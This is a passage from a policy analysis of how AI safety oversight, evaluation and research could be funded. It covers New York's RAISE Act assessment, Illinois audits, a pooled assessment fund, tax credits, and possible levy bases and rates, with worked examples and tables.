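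The attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The Act doesn't make clear whether developers' payments can also cover that unit. Unlike the British construction levy, it doesn't cap the total charge or give developers a vote on it. The charge is unlikely to be large at first, since the oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

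### How will New York divide the bill?

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and only three developers have to pay. Developer A makes most of its money from other products, while B and C sell only AI.

| Developer | Total revenue | AI revenue | Equal shares | By total revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
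| A | $360bn | $20bn | $2.0m | $5.4m | $2.0m |
| B | $38bn | $38bn | $2.0m | $0.57m | $3.8m |
| C | $2bn | $2bn | $2.0m | $0.03m | $0.2m |

Total revenue is easy to find in company accounts, and the Act already uses it to decide who is a large developer. But it would make A pay nine tenths of the cost of oversight even though B has the larger AI business. AI revenue would reflect that difference better, though a company that puts AI into its search engine or office software would have to decide how much of the revenue to count. Equal shares would be simple, but they would be heaviest for the smallest company and do not fit well with the words "pro rata".

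The department could also charge each developer for the staff time spent on it. But a developer that reported more incidents would then pay more, which would discourage the reporting that the Act is meant to produce.

Registration opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. The department can set the formula by regulation but does not appear to have published one by early December.

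### What happens to a developer that does not pay?

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it fails to pay on time, the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed, after notice and a hearing.

It is unclear whether the developer would then pay once or twice. DWT describes the penalty as recovery of the unpaid assessment, which would mean that a developer that refuses to pay $600,000 mainly risks having to pay it later. But the Act lists the sum among civil penalties that come on top of any other liability, so the office could argue that the developer owes $1.2 million.

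The Act's other penalties do not cover refusal to pay the assessment. The office can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file the disclosure statement or leaving false information in it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. For a company with billions in revenue, the ban on operating in New York is a much bigger threat than these fines, though the Act does not explain how the state would enforce it.

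A bigger risk to the charge may be a successful challenge to the Act itself. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks New York's and California's could be prime targets. MultiState notes that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could help it survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce.

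The German chamber is the closest match among the training arrangements because its compulsory fees also pay for oversight. The charge on developers gives them no reason to do more safety work, since doing more does not reduce their share. Any effect on safety will have to come from the reports and the fines.

### The research centre at Binghamton

On the day registration opened, Hochul's office also announced plans for the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. The centre will test frontier AI systems independently, study whether they behave as intended and train AI safety experts, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. Developers have to pay for the oversight office, which collects incident reports, but not for the centre.

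The centre has $55 million from other sources, which Binghamton University announced in February in *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026). Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million. The other $25 million is a research capital investment from the state, according to the university. Governments usually spend capital money on buildings and equipment, so the donors' share may have to cover most of the salaries.

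The $55 million is about one and a half times what the Alignment Project had raised by February, a substantial commitment for one state. But the gift will run out, whereas the department can collect its assessment every year. The legislature could also have charged developers for the centre, and there is a good argument for doing so, since the centre will test their products. But the public will benefit from the research, and a centre that takes no money from developers avoids the suspicion that fell on Epoch AI. The centre will still need developers' cooperation, because the RAISE Act does not require them to give outside researchers access to their models.

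### Illinois's audits

New York's original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance and report to the attorney general every year. Legislators dropped this requirement before the final negotiations. Illinois has now adopted a similar one in SB 315. The law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large frontier developers must have independent audits from 2028.

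Who pays the auditor affects how much an audit can be trusted. American companies normally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and New York's abandoned requirement would have worked in much the same way. If Illinois developers hire their own auditors, the requirement will resemble a train-or-pay rule without the option to pay, because each developer must buy its own audit and no money goes into a common pool.

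This avoids free riding, because no developer can rely on a rival's audit. It funds oversight, not research, although regular demand for audits may encourage more people to learn how to examine AI models, which would also help other developers. The main weakness is that a developer could look for the least demanding auditor the law allows.

### A fund that chooses the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose an AI Assessment Fund to deal with that weakness. Developers would pay into a shared pool, and the fund would choose the assessors and pay them. The contribution would be

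payment = 0.05% × capital spending on general-purpose AI

A developer with $1 billion in capital spending would owe $500,000, and one with $20 billion would owe $10 million. Raising $71 million, roughly what METR attracted in commitments in six months, would take $142 billion of capital spending. The charge would be tiny relative to each developer's spending, but the sums raised could be large by the standards of independent evaluation. It would be easier to apply to a developer that builds its own data centres than to one that rents computing power, since rent is not usually capital spending.

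The case for the fund is that assessors paid by developers have a conflict of interest. Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report would end the contract, writing one would cost the assessor $5 million. Few assessors would lie for the money, but many findings are matters of judgment, and it is easy to give a valued client the benefit of the doubt. The developer can also ask several assessors how they would approach the work and hire the most lenient. With a fund between them, the developer cannot reward or punish the assessor for its findings.

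Good evidence for this comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with nearly 500 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the pool would achieve without random assignment and rechecks. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also choose the assessors, but it would probably need to check their work as well.

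Measuring smoke from a chimney is simpler than judging whether a model might deceive its developer. A second assessor of the model may honestly reach a different conclusion, so bias is harder to detect and rechecks are less informative.

After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, much as AI developers will fund New York's office, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. The AI Assessment Fund would be a bigger change than this reform.

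The fund is most like the kind of training levy that pays for public colleges, because all the firms pay and someone else decides how the money is spent. A developer could not reduce its bill by commissioning its own tests. Developers that spend more on building models would subsidise others, since a model that cost ten times as much to build does not necessarily cost ten times as much to assess. Large developers might object to this, as some large British construction firms do.

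Developers would also lose control over who examines them, and OpenAI has kept some of that control in its pilot with outside assessors. But a developer with safe models would benefit, because customers and governments would put more trust in a verdict that it could not buy. Evaluators that refuse developers' money would have to decide whether pooled payments were independent enough. If they accepted the payments, philanthropists could spend less on testing and more on research, which the fund is not designed to support.

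All this depends on who runs the fund. If developers controlled its board, they could choose lenient assessors together instead of separately. Even with the fund, assessors would still need a law or the developer's consent to access unreleased models.

### A tax credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a tax credit for safety research. This is the opposite of a levy, because other taxpayers would pay part of the cost of research that the developer chooses. The credit would support research but not oversight.

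A credit makes each extra dollar of research cheaper, as a levy-grant scheme does for training, but the rate has to be high to solve the free-rider problem. With a 20 per cent credit, the safety result that costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers would still cost 8, twice what it is worth to any one of them. A developer would fund it alone only if the credit were more than 60 per cent. A 20 per cent credit is enough if the result is worth 9 to one developer, but if it is worth 12, that developer would have paid for it anyway and the credit of 2 is deadweight.

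A developer could also claim a credit and keep the result secret, unless the law required publication. Requiring publication would also call for a higher credit rate. In the earlier example, a result is worth 12 to its developer if secret but 9 if rivals have it too, so the developer would lose 3 by publishing. A 20 per cent credit for published work offers only 2, so the developer would forgo the credit and keep the result secret.

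The United States already has a general research tax credit, which can reach 20 per cent of spending above a base amount. Much of what developers call safety research probably qualifies, so a new credit would have to offer more. Paying only for spending above a base is a sensible way to limit deadweight, because it excludes research a company was already doing. But it also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research or move spending between years, as happened with the Dutch tax deduction for training.

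Developers have more reason to like the proposed tax credit for safety research than a levy, since it lowers their taxes and leaves them in charge of the research. Start-ups that make losses and owe no tax would benefit least, unless the government paid them the credit in cash. Universities and nonprofits, which do much of the research that everyone can use, would gain little unless the credit also covered money that companies gave them. A credit has the advantage over a levy of needing no fund, board or grant applications, but the tax authority would have to decide what counts as safety research, a job for which it has no obvious expertise.

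### Taxes on AI for wider purposes

Other proposals would tax AI and set the money aside for public purposes, including safety. Some would tax computing power, and others the text that models process. These taxes resemble the levies that fund training colleges. Legislators could allocate the revenue to oversight, research or both.

Governments have sometimes kept training levy money for other uses, which suggests some caution about such promises. If a tax had several purposes, safety could easily end up with the smallest share, because alignment research has very few voters behind it compared with schools and unemployed workers. Writing a minimum percentage for safety into the law would help. In Germany, a tax would at least not require proof of a group benefit.

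Anthropic and Senator Bernie Sanders both made proposals in 2026 that address jobs and the sharing of wealth, but would not fund oversight or safety research. The idea behind them goes back at least to 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government might take about 3 per cent of the revenue from AI models and redistribute it. Applied to OpenAI's revenue that year, this would have raised about $390 million, roughly four fifths of what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety. Sanders also called that year for a "robot tax" on large companies to help workers harmed by AI.

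A tax meant to share wealth should grow with the profits from AI and the wages it displaces. The right size for a safety levy depends on what useful research and testing cost, which could stay fairly small even if AI revenue grew tenfold. The two also appeal to different people, since someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may still worry about losing a job to it. A tax on AI that funded retraining for displaced workers would be a training levy in the original sense, though companies would be paying to train people they did not plan to hire.

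## How could a safety levy be designed, and how much would it raise?

A safety levy would need a base, a rate and rules for spending the money. Most training levies use payroll as the base, but payroll is a poor measure of the size of an AI developer's business.

### Payroll, profit and revenue

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A payroll levy would not apply to this spending, but it would rise whenever the company hired another safety researcher. It would also give developers a small extra reason to use AI instead of staff. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that ordinary payroll taxes already give employers such a reason, since employers owe them only on what they pay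 people.

A levy on profit would be an unreliable source of money because developers' profits are small, erratic or absent, though it might seem fairer to companies that are losing money and may struggle to pay. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue grew by 47 per cent. A 1 per cent levy on operating profit would have raised $9.7 million from Anthropic in the second quarter and nothing in the third. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the risks from very large models, but at present such a tax would collect little from either company.

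Revenue is steadier and easier to check, at least for a company that publishes accounts. Anthropic has published accounts since it listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI's figures still come mostly from press reports. The law should use revenue from a completed year rather than the annualised figures developers prefer to quote. OpenAI's annualised figure, as Landymore explains it, adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. The law would also have to settle whether to count the full value of sales through a cloud company or only the developer's share.

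A company could lower its bill by bundling AI with products the levy does not cover. Faivre and Cen suggest that anything a company markets as AI should count as AI. This would cover an office package advertised for its AI assistant, though it would also count the spreadsheet in the package.

### Capital spending and computing power

Capital spending appears in company accounts too, but developers can avoid a charge on it by renting computing capacity. About $121.3 billion of Anthropic's commitments are to Google's cloud business. Under the proposed AI Assessment Fund, Google would owe 0.05% of what it spends building data centres, while Anthropic might owe nothing for using them. If the charge covered all of Anthropic's commitments, Anthropic would owe about $448 million, or $22 million a year over the two decades they span. But Google and Anthropic would then both pay the charge on some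 of the same machines.

Faivre and Cen discuss a tax on buying computing power from data centres, which would cover both training models and running them for customers. Large developers could avoid it by building their own data centres. The tax could also apply to internal use, but there is no sale price to base it on, so the charge would have to be a fixed amount per unit of use. An hour on an old chip would then be taxed as much as an hour on a new one that does far more work.

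Another possible levy base is training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. New York and California already use it to decide which companies are frontier developers. But a compute levy would charge a start-up before it has any sales, and it would charge a developer more for putting extra computing power into safety training. If a better method let a developer train an equally capable model with half the operations, a levy proportional to compute would halve, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Developers could also reduce or avoid the levy by staying just below a threshold or building on a model that somebody else had trained.

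### Taxing tokens

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and developers often bill customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritise studying a tax on tokens, which providers would pay as a percentage of the price. Their aim is to protect government revenue and living standards if AI displaces workers, but the same tax could fund safety work.

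They compare the token tax with a tax on computing operations. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and an improvement halves the operations it needs. The tax on operations would halve, although the website is worth as much as before. They argue that the token tax would stay the same, which is true if it is a fixed sum per token. But they describe a percentage of the price, so if competition makes companies pass the saving on to customers and the price halves, the token tax halves too. This makes it close to a levy on revenue.

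They also rate both taxes highly for how easily governments could audit them, and think that the token tax poses less risk to innovation. The rating for audits seems generous. A developer could split the same text into fewer tokens, substitute a cheaper model or leave out tokens that the model uses for reasoning but never shows the customer. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks, to use in order until one succeeds:

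- The cloud company that runs the model compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records.
- If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil.
- As a last resort, auditors examine how the model produces its output, which requires access to the developer's secrets.

They accept that the first two checks are unsolved technical problems, so for now every audit would need the last one. The first check also requires a cloud company that is independent of the developer, and Google, for example, is not independent when it runs its own models.

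The proposed tax would exempt sales to businesses that use AI to provide other products or services, so as not to distort production. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, so the exemption would remove much of the tax base. It would also do little good, because a safety levy needs a rate that is only a small fraction of 10 per cent, which would distort production little.

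### Who would really pay?

A levy on tokens or revenue rises with each sale, so developers would probably add some of it to their prices, especially if all their competitors owed it. At a rate of 0.5%, a customer who spends $1,000 a month would pay at most about $5 more. A charge on training is harder to pass on immediately because it does not raise the cost of serving the next customer, but it may lead a developer to train fewer or smaller models.

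| Levy base | Measurement | Main way to avoid it | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Easy | Replace staff with contractors or AI | Staff and customers |
| AI revenue | Fairly easy, except in mixed businesses | Bundle AI with other products | Customers and developers |
| Capital spending | Easy | Rent computing power | Builders of data centres, then their customers |
| Training compute | Possible with data-centre records | Train elsewhere or below the threshold | Developers at first |
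| Tokens sold | Hard to verify | Under-report tokens or run models privately | Mostly customers |

AI revenue looks like the best base for a levy, and training compute is more useful for deciding which companies should pay it. Faivre and Cen reach a compatible view from general tax theory. A tax meant to discourage a harm should closely track that harm, but one that pays for oversight can reasonably be based on revenue or profit.

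### What would a levy on revenue raise?

OpenAI had annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Landymore. A levy of 0.05% on that revenue would raise $25 million a year, and 0.5% would raise $250 million. Anthropic reported $81 billion that month, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

| Revenue | Amount | Levy at 0.05% | Levy at 0.5% |
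|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised | $50bn | $25m | $250m |
| Anthropic, annualised | $81bn | $40.5m | $405m |
| Both, annualised | $131bn | $65.5m | $655m |
| Anthropic, actual, January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | $16.6m | $166m |

As the last row shows, a levy on actual revenue would raise much less than one on annualised revenue while a company is growing this fast. Google and Microsoft would add to the total, but the amount depends on how AI revenue is defined. If the levy covered everything they sell, each $100 billion in sales would raise another $50 million at the lower rate, and the two companies would probably pay most of the levy.

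Even the lower rate, which would raise $65.5 million, would make a difference to some kinds of work. That would cover everything the Alignment Project had raised by February ($36 million), the cash that MATS received in 2025 ($20.9 million) and the AI Safety Fund's latest round of grants ($5 million). It is also more than six times what Congress allowed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for 2026, which Faivre and Cen put at up to $10 million. But it is much less than the $1.75 billion that the main philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026. The higher rate would raise more than those funders gave in 2025, and matching what they expected to give in 2026 would take about 1.3 per cent of the two companies' annualised revenue.

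A fixed rate could also produce far more money than a fund could spend well. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $1.4 billion in 2025 and $17.0 billion in 2026. At a rate of 0.05%, its quarterly payment would have risen about twelvefold, from $0.7 million to $8.5 million, but the number of people able to do good alignment research did not grow that much. England's apprenticeship levy took about seven years to go from surplus to deficit, and an AI levy's balance could change much faster.

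The alternative is to set the fund's budget first and divide it among developers in proportion to their AI revenue. A budget of $150 million would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about 0.11% of their annualised revenue, and the rate would halve if their revenue doubled. Developers could not predict their rate exactly, but they would know the total. The legislature would have to decide how much safety work it wanted, which seems better than letting the amount depend on how fast AI revenue grows.

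### Should a developer's own safety work reduce its bill?

The levy could follow a levy-grant design, or it could copy Quebec's train-or-pay rule and exempt whatever a developer spends on safety itself:

payment = the greater of zero and (0.5% × AI revenue − eligible safety spending)

An exemption has some advantages. Developers employ many of the best researchers and have the newest models, and they would resist the levy less if they could keep the money. If only published work counted, the exemption would also reward sharing. The result in the earlier example costs 10 and is worth 12 to its developer if kept secret, but 9 if rivals have it too. A developer that still owes levy would gain 9 by publishing, because the exemption repays the whole cost, and only 2 by keeping the result secret. Once it has met its obligation, it would lose 1 by publishing and so would again do better to keep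 the result secret.

Much of a developer's ordinary work can pass for safety work. Suppose a developer with AI revenue of $50 billion owes a levy of $250 million. It already spends $60 million on alignment research and outside tests, and several hundred million on training its models to behave as customers want. Its accountants can search the existing budget for spending to count toward the levy.

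| Existing work that the developer claims | Amount | Levy still owed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and outside tests | $60m | $190m |
| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | $90m | $100m |
| Part of the work on following instructions accurately | $100m | 0 |

If developers can deduct safety spending from the levy, each dollar of existing work that a developer relabels as safety research cuts its bill by a dollar. This need not involve lying, since a model that deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood an instruction is unsafe, as is one that helps somebody build a weapon. But the developer has done nothing new, other developers have learned nothing and the fund has received nothing. A dollar of new research would cut the bill by the same amount, but relabelling costs almost nothing, so the developer will do that first. A grant covering 20 per cent of a project's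 cost tempts developers less, since relabelling a dollar of work earns only 20 cents and the fund can turn down the application.

Faivre and Cen describe another kind of exemption, which would lower the tax on systems that do well on safety benchmarks. They warn that a firm could qualify without reducing the risk much. For instance, a developer could train its model on questions like those in the benchmark. A fixed test would also soon be out of date.

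A law could narrow the definition by classifying spending by who received the money rather than by its purpose. Payments to outside evaluators, grants to universities and stipends for researchers at other organisations all leave records, and the developer cannot use them to improve its own product in secret. Staff costs are much harder to classify. They could count only if the developer published the results within, say, a year, or filed them confidentially with a government institute if publication would help somebody make a weapon. A cap on exemptions would limit the revenue lost to bad claims. If exemptions could cover no more than half the levy, the developer in the example would still pay at least $125 million.

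Audits would need to be thorough. Suppose auditors check one claim in ten, and a developer whose claim is rejected must pay the levy it avoided plus an equal penalty. A doubtful claim of $1 million then saves $1 million and costs $200,000 on average, so the developer gains by making it. Quebec would find it hard to examine every claim from more than 9,000 employers, but an AI levy would have only a handful of payers, so auditors could examine every large claim. Accountants can confirm that a developer spent the money, but only people who understand the research can judge whether it was safety work, and they would probably have to come from the same small field as the people they were checking.

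On balance, a levy-grant design looks safer, perhaps with a capped exemption for payments to outsiders, because exempting internal spending lets developers keep funding only their own work.

### Who should run the fund?

A government body could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and would answer to elected politicians. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) argues that such a body might also test models more independently than private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the work itself instead of building an industry of certified assessors. The main difficulty is staff, because people who can test advanced models can earn far more at the companies that make them. Many would have worked for a developer or would hope to, so Khan wants rules on conflicts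 of interest and a waiting period between jobs at a developer and at the government body.

The size of the budget could affect how strict the testing is. OpenAI's proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but let a developer go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. An underfunded evaluator would miss more deadlines, which would benefit developers that want to release quickly. Khan reports that a draft bill in the House implies about $100 million a year for the federal centre. Developers could easily afford this, since it is less than 0.08% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue. They should not have the power to vote it down, however, because they could benefit from underfunding.

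A mixed board, like those that run Britain's construction levies, would draw on developers' knowledge of which problems matter. But the industry has so few companies that a board member from one developer would often be judging proposals that could help or embarrass a direct rival. A board controlled by developers would also probably spend too little. One compromise would be to give developers, independent researchers and members of the public a third of the seats each, and to exclude developers from decisions on individual grants and evaluators. Many researchers would be applying for the money, so those on the board should not receive grants while they serve.

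An independent foundation could pay higher salaries than a government and would be less affected by a change of minister. But it would spend compulsory payments without answering to voters, so someone would need the power to appoint and remove its trustees. Khan warns that a grant-making body, whoever runs it, influences which methods and assessors develop, and could quietly come to prefer those that suit the industry. Publishing the reasons for grants and rejections would make such a bias easier to notice.

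### What should it buy?

The different kinds of work need different payment rules. A yield of about $65 million might be divided like this:

| Use | Amount | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $30m | Open competition with expert review |
| Evaluations | $20m | Fund assigns the evaluator and pays a fixed fee |
| Incident database | $5m | Fixed budget for several years |
| Trainee researchers | $10m | Stipend goes to the trainee, who chooses a mentor |

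The research money would fund about 50 grants of the size that the Alignment Project gives. The database needs a guaranteed budget because it will sometimes publish things that embarrass the government or the companies that fund it. Developers could be required to refund the stipend of any trainee they hired within two years. This would address poaching directly, and the refund would be too small, compared with the salaries developers offer, to deter hiring.

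If the fund raises more than it can spend well, it should keep enough to finish the projects it has promised to support, including multi-year ones, and use the rest to lower the next year's levy. Lowering the levy gives developers a reason to want the fund to spend little, which is another argument for keeping them out of grant decisions.

The legislature should schedule regular reviews of the levy, perhaps every three years, as with the British construction levies. A compute threshold that covers the right companies today may cover dozens of minor ones by the first review. Reviewers should ask whether other developers use the results and whether evaluators have found problems that the companies missed, since the number of grants is weak evidence of either. Some research will take longer than three years to prove useful, so reviewers should be able to change the rate without cancelling existing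 grants.

### Competition law

Even a levy set by law would bring rival developers together. The fund would hold each company's revenue figures, and evaluators would learn its release dates. Officials should collect this information and give the board only totals. If developers agreed to add the same surcharge to every customer's bill, that would still be illegal price fixing, even though the levy itself was compulsory.

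A state AI fund controlled by developers might not share the state's immunity from federal competition law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental regulation board, most of whose members were practising dentists, could not claim that immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. An AI fund that officials supervised closely would have a stronger claim.

### Federal law and other countries

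An American state that set up a levy might soon lose it to federal law. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt a national version of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrides them before the federal system works, neither will be operating. This gap would be worse for a state fund, because its income would stop while its researchers still expected to be paid. The fund could protect them by setting aside the full cost of each grant when it makes the award. Congress could also leave state levies in place until a federal one had started.

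A federal levy might be easier to pass than other AI laws. Faivre and Cen note that tax measures can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes. But the procedure excludes provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Senators could probably use it to set the levy's rate, but perhaps not to require developers to publish their research or give evaluators access to their models.

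Most other countries would need to collect the levy from developers based abroad. A levy on capital spending or training compute would raise nothing from a company that trains its models elsewhere, and could lead a domestic company to move. Irwin and colleagues would charge for tokens where the customer is, and a levy on revenue could also be based on the customer's location. If a foreign developer sold $4 billion of AI services a year in Britain, a 0.05% levy on those sales would raise $2 million wherever its servers were.

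The United States might retaliate against a levy. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed the local revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that several countries act together, because a group with a large market is harder to threaten. A levy of 0.05 per cent would give the United States less reason to retaliate than the digital taxes, which were typically 2 or 3 per cent.

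A levy is harder to collect on models that anybody can download. A Chinese developer may earn nothing when a British company runs the developer's model on its own computers, and Irwin and colleagues admit they have no ready solution. They propose research into an international register of advanced chips and ways of monitoring what the chips do, which would be too much surveillance for a small levy. Charging cloud companies that sell access to downloadable models would be simpler, though users who run the models on their own computers would not pay. Letting those users have the fund's research free would at least make their models safer for everybody else.

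### Would a levy hold back smaller developers?

Large companies can absorb new costs more easily than start-ups, and may even welcome rules that keep competitors out. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, as New York does, helps only until they reach that figure. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer that grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe $2.5 million. An allowance like the one in Britain's apprenticeship levy would avoid this:

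payment = 0.5% × (AI revenue − $500 million)

A developer with revenue of $501 million would owe $5,000, and one with $600 million would owe $500,000. The allowance would reduce the yield from OpenAI and Anthropic by less than 1 per cent.

A levy could even make it easier for a small company to compete. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that start-ups reach when they begin to train frontier models. If the fund paid for evaluations, a developer with revenue of $600 million could get a test that might cost $1 million for $500,000, and its larger rivals would pay the rest. Faivre and Cen's worry about lobbying is harder to dismiss. Large firms have the money and expertise to obtain exemptions that shift the burden to smaller ones, which is another reason to keep exemptions few.

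### Would it only replace other money?

Developers could fairly object that they already pay taxes and that protecting the public is the government's job. General taxation spreads the cost more widely and needs no new fund. But companies with large losses may pay little tax on profits, and annual budgets depend on politicians' changing priorities, as Faivre and Cen point out. American tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation.

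The objection is stronger for basic research and training, which taxpayers should help fund, than for evaluations and incident records. The law should also stop the government from cutting its own safety budget as the levy comes in. Otherwise, developers would be funding a tax cut instead of additional safety work.

A levy might also discourage voluntary giving, but developers give too little to shared funds for this to matter much. If OpenAI had owed $25 million this year and had cancelled its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in response, shared safety work would still have gained $17.5 million. A greater concern is that a levy might discourage internal safety work. Faivre and Cen warn that a firm may treat a tax as permission to carry on as before, so paying the levy should not reduce a developer's legal duties or its liability for harm.

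Philanthropists' response to a levy could have a bigger effect than developers'. If the main funders cut the $1.75 billion they planned to give in 2026 by 4% in response to a 0.05% levy, total funding would not rise. Anthropic's accounts show $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations in the third quarter, about fifty times what the company would owe in a year under such a levy. Only some of those donations are likely to go to AI safety, but even a small change in where such donors give could outweigh the levy. Donors who stopped funding evaluations because the levy covered them could instead support work that a government or industry fund would be slow to support, such as research critical of government and industry.
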